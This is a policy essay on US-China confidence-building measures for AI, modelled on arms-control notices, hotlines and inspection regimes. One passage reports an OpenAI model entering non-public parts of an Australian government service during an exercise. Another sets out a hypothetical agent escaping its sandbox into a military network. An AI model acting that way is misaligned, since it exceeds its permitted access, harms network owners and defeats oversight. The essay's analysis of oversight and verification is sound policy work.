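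A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow is a precedent for such a rule. It requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests, with the planned date and the launch and impact areas. A notice for a drone test could give the dates, the area, the number of vehicles and a telephone number for the officer in charge. A radar operator across the border would then know what to expect and, if a drone left the area, could report it without assuming an attack. The neighbour would also learn where to send its intelligence ships. Governments accept that drawback for missile tests, but much military AI testing takes place in simulators, where a rival would see nothing without a notice. States have little reason to announce those tests, which pose no risk of an accidental clash because no drone leaves the ground.

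It is uncertain whether rivals would exchange even this much. Miotto cites research which found that friendly states are fairly open to notification and observation of military cyber exercises, while hostile states prefer to keep their abilities secret. Both groups accepted sharing information about doctrine and organisation.

### Notice of training runs

The closest existing counterpart for frontier models is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or after it becomes clear that it will. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report on planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These notices go to a regulator, whereas a confidence-building measure would have a government send them to its rival, which so far has only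 been proposed.

Suppose countries A and B agree to give each other 42 days' notice of every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in A plans to train a model on 10,000 AI chips for 100 days, starting on 1 June. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the total is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 million seconds, or about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so A's government must notify B by 20 April. Under the Stockholm rules, the state where an exercise takes place gives notice, even if all the troops are foreign. By the same principle, A would also give notice for a foreign company that rented data centres in A.

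Much of the Stockholm form would carry over to training runs. States had to give the name and purpose of the exercise, the command in charge, the area, the forces involved and the dates of each phase. A's notice would name the company and the data centre, describe the model as a general-purpose assistant, and give the number of chips, the expected compute and the dates of the main stages of training. It would not need to disclose the training data or the design of the model. States also had to say how an exercise was related to other notifiable activities, which may be the most important item for AI.

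Without it, the company could avoid filing. Engineers regularly save the weights during training so that a hardware failure does not destroy months of work. The company could stop after 11 days, save the weights and call the rest a new run. Nine such runs, each using 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would produce the same model as the original plan, and none would reach the threshold. Zapad raised the same problem, with several exercises instead of nine runs.

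The remedy is to add up all the compute that went into a set of weights, regardless of who did the work or how often they paused. The AI Act counts cumulative compute for this reason. But anyone who slightly adapted a large public model would then also cross the threshold, and the two governments would receive thousands of pointless notices. If they exempt small additions, a developer can avoid giving notice by splitting a large addition into many small ones. It could also have three subsidiaries train separate models below the threshold and then combine the models, much as an army can put one exercise under three commanders.

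The equivalent of a snap exercise in training is a run that a company plans to keep below the threshold but extends past it because the model is still improving. The agreement could require notice as soon as the plan changes, but B would have trouble telling a real change of plan from an excuse. Observers would be little help, because racks of chips look the same whatever they are computing. The threshold would also need regular revision as developers learn to build stronger models with less compute.

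Even an accurate notice might not reassure B. Neighbours find a military exercise less frightening once they know when the troops will go home, but a training run leaves A with a more capable model. If B believes it is in a race, 42 days' warning may prompt it to start a larger run of its own, and A's company will lobby against giving a competitor that advantage. The case for notice is stronger if the two governments also want to limit training or require safety tests before it begins. B could then use the six weeks to ask what tests A had planned. If B later discovered a large run that A had not announced, it could object to the missing notice without first having to prove that the model was dangerous.

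## Hotlines and incident agreements

Governments can announce exercises and training runs in advance, but not accidents, so rivals also need a quick way to explain an accident before the other side decides what it means. The United States and the Soviet Union built a direct line between their leaders, agreed on rules for their navies, and later opened two offices for routine messages. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI.

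### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered terms. Two days later, Moscow radio broadcast his acceptance of the final deal because the usual route was too slow. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link, which opened on 30 August.

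The Washington-Moscow hotline was a teleprinter line, not the red telephone of popular films. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier in reserve. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Writing gave leaders time to think and removed the risk that an interpreter would soften or sharpen a spoken remark. Operators tested the line every hour to find faults before anyone needed to send a real message.

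The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. The Soviet Union could have taken this as the United States joining the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to tell Egypt. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on. Two days later he used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. Johnson's message was useful because he knew why the aircraft had been sent, and Soviet forces could watch where they went.

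### Rules for warships

American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely in the 1960s, and some captains were too eager to do so. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Pilots flew low over the other side's decks, and crews pointed guns at each other, which left officers very little time to decide whether the threat was a bluff.

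The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 prohibited much of this. Ships watching the other navy had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not practise attacks on ships or do aerobatics over them. Captains had to use agreed flag, sound and light signals to announce what they were doing, for example that submarines were exercising nearby. Each side also had to warn shipping, usually three to five days ahead, of anything dangerous it planned to do at sea.

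The agreement set no distance in metres. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimums, while the US Navy preferred to rely on captains' judgement. The two sides referred the question to a committee and never settled on a number.

US and Soviet naval officers met once a year to review the past year's incidents at sea. They dealt with each other as sailors with a common interest in not losing ships, and kept the meetings away from the press. The reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut off many other contacts.

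By a commonly cited estimate, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that they were far less frequent than before the agreement. But outsiders cannot check the navies' tallies, and officers differ in what they count as an incident. Encounters might also have become calmer without the agreement, because relations between the two governments were already improving in 1972 and American forces were leaving Vietnam. The October 1973 war in the Middle East is stronger evidence that the agreement helped. About 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean, and Washington raised the alert level of its nuclear forces, but the ships avoided any serious collision.

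The rules did not cover submerged submarines, and in 1984 a Soviet one hit the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. They also could not prevent deliberate collisions, as in 1988, when Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet coastal waters.

### Offices for routine messages

The leaders' hotline is poorly suited to routine messages, so in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. Staff have been on duty day and night since 1988. They exchange notices of missile tests and treaty matters in fixed formats, which make mistranslation unlikely. Under New START, the two sides sent each other more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

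In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres for cyber incidents as well. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI channel, but its best-known use was disappointing. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the US election. The message arrived quickly, but Russia continued to deny responsibility.

A government can also receive a notice and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a research rocket off Norway that resembled an American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

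### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but American officials have sometimes struggled to get an answer from Beijing during a crisis. When an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, they spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

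Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the Chinese chain of command. In an article that AsiaOne quoted, she wrote that junior officers have no authority to respond and that nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. Another explanation is political. Chinese officials have long complained that crisis lines make it safer for the US military to operate close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks to punish Washington for House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

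The reason Beijing does not answer a message matters for AI. If the problem is the chain of command, China and the US could authorise duty officers in advance to acknowledge messages and ask basic questions. This would not help if Beijing had decided to stay silent. There are examples of both, so better procedures would probably solve only part of the problem. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

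### Proposals for autonomous systems

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous systems modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. They worried about places such as the South China Sea, where rival forces meet regularly and drones have already been involved in clashes. A human captain can follow a loose order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when the situation has changed. A commander who sends one into a crisis has therefore committed in advance to actions he may regret. Horowitz and Scharre thought the AI of 2021 could not understand broad guidance. Current models can, which weakens this part of their argument, but a navy still cannot be sure how a model will apply the order in a confrontation nobody foresaw.

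Under an incident agreement for uncrewed ships and aircraft, armed forces would agree on how these should behave near each other and discuss any incidents afterwards. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems, keeping them out of some areas and telling rivals some of the rules the systems follow.

The old rules would need changes for uncrewed ships, which would have to recognise flag signals through their cameras. "Well clear" may also need a numeric definition, because engineers need something to test. But if a navy programs its vessels to turn away whenever another ship comes within 500 metres, a rival that learns this can push them out of a disputed channel by sailing straight at them. The annual review might work better than it did for human crews. In the 1970s, a navy had to persuade each captain to change a dangerous habit. With uncrewed ships, it could correct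 every vessel with one software update, although a faulty update would spread just as fast.

Horowitz and Scharre wanted a firmer commitment for nuclear weapons, under which states would keep launch decisions strictly under human control and ban uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons. The ban would affect Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Other governments could see whether a submarine has room for a crew, but could not easily tell how much a president relies on a computer's advice.

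In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Its proceedings covered crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, public reports on models, ways of tracing AI-generated content, joint exercises, and exchanges of datasets and tests. A hotline is for the first hours of a crisis, while incident reports help engineers, who may need months to work out why a system failed and whether another country's system has the same flaw.

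The most recent proposals come from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published theirs in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on nuclear use or attack nuclear command systems by itself, and would protect energy, finance and health care. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments can use the phrase while allowing very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the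 proposals.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists from the White House and State Department. Brookings described the Chinese team as political and foreign policy officials and called the meeting a mismatch. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, published in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady relations, as it had treated climate talks. The Americans wanted to manage specific risks.

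On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the outcome of the September 2026 summit, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The understanding is narrower than the commitment Horowitz and Scharre proposed, and it has no verification. A government could comply with it while using AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and tell the president how many minutes are left. The Geneva talks lapsed when the Trump administration took office.

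Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese Foreign Ministry's announcement that they had agreed on talks between the two governments. Expectations were low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the analyst Paul Triolo predicted that a first meeting might produce some basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model. The talks took place in September during trade consultations, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side.

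Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments published separate accounts of its results on 25 and 26 September. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both that text and the version from China's State Council.

| | American text | Chinese text |
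|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government did not use it. The difference may be purely one of taste, but it could matter if an official later had to decide whether a crashed drone with simple recognition software counts as an "SI incident". Berkowitz also noted that it was unclear what type of incident was meant and what a notification would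 contain.

In early October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the governments still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. It also called for common grades of risk, starting with a definition of "major risk". In a speech on 10 November, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also described a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents.

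Trump and Xi reached a further understanding when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that they agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". These are two different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. The first rule would appear to forbid that, while the second would allow it unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

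It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still described them as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting since. The US government could argue that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

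### An AI agent in a military network

Suppose an American company is testing how well an AI agent can find weaknesses in computer networks. At 2 a.m. the agent gets out of its test environment and enters a Chinese military supply network. The company's monitoring system raises an alarm at 2.40 and an engineer shuts the agent down. At 3 a.m. Chinese officers notice that someone has been in their network and trace the traffic to the United States.

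Part of this has already happened. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally, and the service was not a military one.

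A workable rule for when to send a message would start by requiring companies to tell their own government within an hour whenever an agent leaves the systems it had permission to use and reaches a computer in China. A company would know that this had happened, but nobody knows the amount of harm in the first hour. The type of target is a better test than harm, but the company may see only a list of numerical addresses and have no idea that they belong to an army. Officials would therefore review the reports and forward to Beijing those that might involve armed forces, nuclear systems or essential services. Without this filter, Beijing would also receive notices about minor cases, such as an agent guessing a password on a university website, and its duty officers would soon stop reading them.

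In Bessent's description of the channel, each government reports incidents involving its own models, so the message would come from Washington, but it is unclear which office would send it. AsiaOne noted that responsibility for AI and national security is spread across the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon, and the Treasury has led the talks. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles AI, while the officers looking at the intrusion work for the armed forces. The Norwegian rocket incident shows the danger of that gap. A permanent office on each side, staffed at all hours like the risk reduction centres, could take the company's report and pass it to the people who need it. The Chinese office would also need permission to confirm at once that it had received the message and was checking it. Otherwise, Freeman's delay of several days would make the channel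 useless.

**What must it contain?** The first message should be short, since waiting for a full investigation would defeat its purpose. It could give:

- the time the agent entered, the addresses it came from and the accounts it used;
- who was running it and why, and whether any part of the government was involved;
- whether it has stopped, and whether copies might still be running elsewhere;
- what it read, changed or left behind, as far as the company knows;
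- what remains unknown, when the next message will come and whom to call before then.

China would have reason to doubt the notice, because a government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident. The notice would be more believable if it included details that let China lock the agent out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese officers think the intrusion is as likely to be deliberate as accidental, and expect Washington to send a notice after 90 per cent of accidents and a false one after 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. A notice then raises the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. If the notice must list the accounts and addresses the agent used, a real attacker would lose access by sending it, and might do so only 10 per cent of the time. The probability of an accident then rises to 0.45 / (0.45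 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. China can also compare the list with its own records, as Soviet forces could watch Johnson's aircraft in 1967. A notice that arrives before 3 a.m. is even more convincing, because China has not yet accused anyone.

The message may still come too late. Jiang described a case in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened. If China's defences had struck back at 2.01, the engineer would have been no help. A hotline between people needs to be paired with a rule that people must approve any counterattack. Sisson proposed something close to this for the most sensitive targets.

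Both governments also spy on each other's networks, which gives them a reason to keep the channel narrow. A detailed notice from Washington would show China a weakness that American intelligence might be using. Silence would also give information away, because with the numbers above, an intrusion that Washington did not report would be 90 per cent likely to be deliberate. Even if the governments agreed not to treat silence as proof, their intelligence analysts would still infer that an unreported intrusion was probably deliberate.

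## On-site inspection of weapons, factories and data centres

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place where a state carries out an agreement. A government can sometimes check a rival's hotline explanation against its own radar tracks or computer logs, but it has no such record of what is inside the rival's missile silos or data centres, so it has to send people to look. American and Russian officers counted each other's nuclear warheads this way, and international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Plans for inspecting data centres draw on both kinds of inspection.

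### Counting the warheads on one missile

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Both sides first declared what they had, and inspectors then checked those declarations. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two countries first exchanged data within 45 days of the treaty's start in February 2011 and then updated it every six months. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own serial number. Between updates, each government notified the other of changes, such as a heavy bomber spending more than 24 hours outside its home country, the Arms Control Association reported.

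To inspect a Russian base with missiles in silos, the Americans gave at least 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing in Russia. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* (2010) set most of the rules for what followed. Within an hour of hearing the name, Russia had to stop any missile, or any container big enough to hide one, from leaving the base. Crews also could not start adding or removing warheads. Russia then had up to 24 hours to bring the inspectors there. At the base, the escorts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check.

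Silo lids look alike, so the inspectors used a satellite receiver to confirm they were at the right silo. They watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened the silo and took out the front section, the part of the missile that holds the warheads. They could follow the vehicle that carried it to a closed hall. They checked the hall for spare warheads and could then watch or seal the doors while Russian technicians worked inside. When the doors opened, each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look at the front section from within five metres and count the warheads.

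Technicians covered each warhead before the inspectors saw it, which hid its exact shape but still let the inspectors count the warheads. Inspectors could measure hard covers beforehand, so Russia could not easily hide two warheads under one cover.

If the escorts said that an object on the front section was not nuclear, they could prove it with a neutron detector. To set the threshold, they took two background readings at least 50 metres away, averaged them and added four times the square root of the average. With an average background of 100 counts, the threshold was 100 + 4 × 10, or 140. The random variation in such a count is roughly its square root, so the reading from an object that emitted no neutrons would almost never exceed 140 by chance. The treaty provided for using the detector only to clear objects that the host had declared non-nuclear, not to study the warheads.

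New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. By February 2023 the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The inspection total had not changed since 2020, when the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* gave the same figure, because the pandemic halted inspections that March and they never resumed. Full quotas for both countries over nine years come to 324, so they used practically every inspection the treaty allowed.

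Ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons would probably detect large-scale cheating, even in an arsenal of hundreds of missiles. If one missile in five carried an undeclared extra warhead, a single random check would find one 20 per cent of the time, and ten checks would find at least one 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only one missile in a hundred carried an extra warhead, ten checks would find one less than 10 per cent of the time, but cheating on that scale would barely change the balance of forces. Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that the prospect of such discoveries would deter cheating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

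New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, whereas START I (1991) assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. Under START I's rules, the United States had more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, while the Pentagon put the true number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. An AI agreement would face a similar choice. It could assume that a data centre is doing the largest training run its chips could perform, which is easy to check but would usually overstate the computation. Or it could count the computation actually done, which is much harder to establish by inspection.

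### Thirteen years at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, while the other side's inspectors watched. Crews burned, crushed or blew up most of the missiles, but they could first remove the nuclear device and the guidance system, so the most valuable parts survived. Destroying AI chips under a treaty would similarly leave intact the model weights trained on them.

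A total ban is easier to inspect than a limit, since a single banned missile proves a violation. But a factory at Votkinsk in Russia made inspection harder. It had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a legal missile whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its gate day and night for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. Both teams could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but neither could move freely inside the plant it watched. At Votkinsk, the Americans could also X-ray missile canisters.

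Monitoring a site's gate works well for missiles, which are too big to leave any other way. It would also work for newly made AI chips, which leave a factory in boxes, but not for trained models, which can be sent out of a data centre over a network cable.

### Inspecting companies that make lawful products

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, is the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies. It covers an industry whose ordinary products are close to weapons, whereas missiles have no civilian customers. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Similarly, a data centre can run a customer-service chatbot one week and train a prohibited model the next.

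The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the most relevant chemicals on three lists, and a plant's duties depend on which of them it makes and how much. A plant that makes more than one tonne of thiodiglycol a year must declare it, and above ten tonnes it must accept inspections. For phosgene, the limits are 30 and 200 tonnes. Like a compute threshold, these limits are meant to exempt small users. Many plants that make no listed chemical must also accept inspections, because their equipment could be switched to weapons work.

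The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out about 240 industrial inspections in a normal year. At plants that make phosgene or unlisted chemicals, inspectors give five days' notice and stay for no more than 24 hours. They tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may take samples. Samples can reveal a banned substance because it can leave traces in pipes and drains, but a chip keeps no trace of past calculations once its operator has cleared the memory.

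Eight states declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. OPCW inspectors oversaw the destruction, which ended in July 2023 when the United States destroyed its last munition. This is probably the greatest success of any disarmament inspectorate, but it covers only the stockpiles that governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later found that its air force used sarin in 2017.

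Companies accepted inspection partly because of managed access, a set of rules that lets the host protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The host may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that inspectors do not learn the recipe of a new drug. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of seeing all of them. In return, a host that limits access must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance some other way.

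A government can take this protection too far. The 1998 US law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. Any other member could also cite national security to keep inspectors out.

Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of the council's 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state must let the inspectors past the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, though it can use managed access once they are inside.

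No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that did so might have to reveal how it learned about the site, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could face a request in return. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England but did not demand access to a Russian laboratory. The procedure may have discouraged some governments from cheating, though nobody can measure this effect. But after almost 30 years without a request, a government planning a secret programme would have little reason to expect one.

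### What inspectors could see in a data centre

Suppose country A declares a data centre with 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers and says the centre only runs finished models for customers. Inspectors from country B could count the servers, open some at random and compare the chips' serial numbers with the declaration. They could also read the electricity meters and check whether the cooling system is much too large for the declared number of chips.

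Inspectors could also trace the cables between servers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that with 2025 methods, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. If A had linked its servers only with slow cables, B could be fairly confident that nobody was training a large model there. That inference will weaken if developers learn to train with slower connections.

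A surprise visit would reveal much less about the computation itself. Freezing a missile base works because a crew cannot get rid of a missile in an hour. In that time, A's engineers could stop a training run, copy the weights elsewhere and load a chatbot. Checking computation therefore requires either permanent inspectors or equipment that records activity between visits.

Inspectors could learn some of the rest by interviewing people such as the technicians who installed the servers and the researchers who use them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could realistically keep in touch with a group of that size, and might notice if fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town. Interviews are less reliable when the home government sends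 someone to listen. In 2002 and 2003, most Iraqi weapons scientists refused to meet UN inspectors without an official witness or a tape recorder.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe developers are not on course to make such a system safe, so the draft would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under a Director-General would run the inspections.

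The draft limits training compute. The right-hand column below shows how long training would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It assumes that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their top speed, for a combined rate of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

| Compute used in training | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
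| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor it | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine | More than 2 years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | More than 73 days |

The ban starts at a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act requires developers to give notice. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict what size of model will be dangerous, and because better methods keep producing stronger models from the same compute. To limit such improvements, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train.

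Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared and monitored site within 120 days. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

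Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 chips because very few individuals own that many, and because breaking the main limit with 16 would take two years, too long for most people who might try. But a group with 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could break the limit on further training in under 11 weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to drop to eight chips, though they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

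Verification at the declared sites would be continuous, using resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and eventually devices on the chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in writing before it began. The technical body's staff could see all the code and training data under supervision, and inspectors would check that the code used only methods from an approved list. They could not take data or storage devices away. If nobody could tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The US government already keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but the declared sites in the US would also have to admit Chinese inspectors.

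For suspected secret sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to accept up to 20 a year and open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and the inspected country must approve the inspectors. As long as the United States and China sit on the council, each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical convention avoids this by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection. A majority rule would not help with two members, so New START might be a better model, because it gave each side a quota of inspections that the other could not vote down.

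Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign. They suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows. Their argument for the full version depends on how likely a government thinks superintelligence is to be catastrophic. One that puts the risk near their figure of 10 per cent might accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, while one that considers it remote has no reason to. But many of the inspection methods would also suit a much looser agreement, such as one that allowed large training runs after safety tests.

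### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

The main objection to inspecting data centres is that inspectors would learn commercial and military secrets. An American missile inspector in Russia could not steal a warhead, but an inspector in an AI laboratory might remember a training method that gave the company a year's lead over its competitors, or leave behind a device that copied the weights. A company would also worry about rivals learning how it arranges and cools its chips, and an intelligence agency would not want foreigners to know what it was looking for.

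Managed access addresses much of this problem. In the example above, A could cover its screens, search the inspectors for electronic devices and let them choose 50 of the 1,250 servers. A's own technicians would open the chosen servers while the inspectors read the serial numbers. Under New START, the host similarly took photographs with its own camera at the inspectors' request. B would learn little beyond how many chips A had and how A had connected them.

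Covering secrets during an inspection works when inspectors can do their job without seeing them. They can count chips while learning almost nothing about the model's secrets, just as they could count warheads without learning their design. The method fails when inspectors need to see the secret itself. To confirm that a training run uses only approved methods, the inspectors MIRI proposes would need to read the code, which is what the company most wants to hide.

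Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), prefer to have machines do most of the inspection. The report, which Scher also co-authored, examines how states could verify many kinds of agreement, including rules that let AI development continue. It does not propose a halt. For rules on what data centres compute, one scheme would install special-purpose verification hardware in them. The two sides would also build a shared data centre, which both had examined, to run checks without revealing either side's data to the other. Companies would admit fewer foreign inspectors and would not have to show them their code.

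The drawback is that this would take years. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then. MIRI also hopes to replace many inspectors with secure devices on the chips, and cites an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop. Until then, it plans to rely on people and switch off whatever they cannot check. This could start sooner, but companies and armies would find it much harder to accept.

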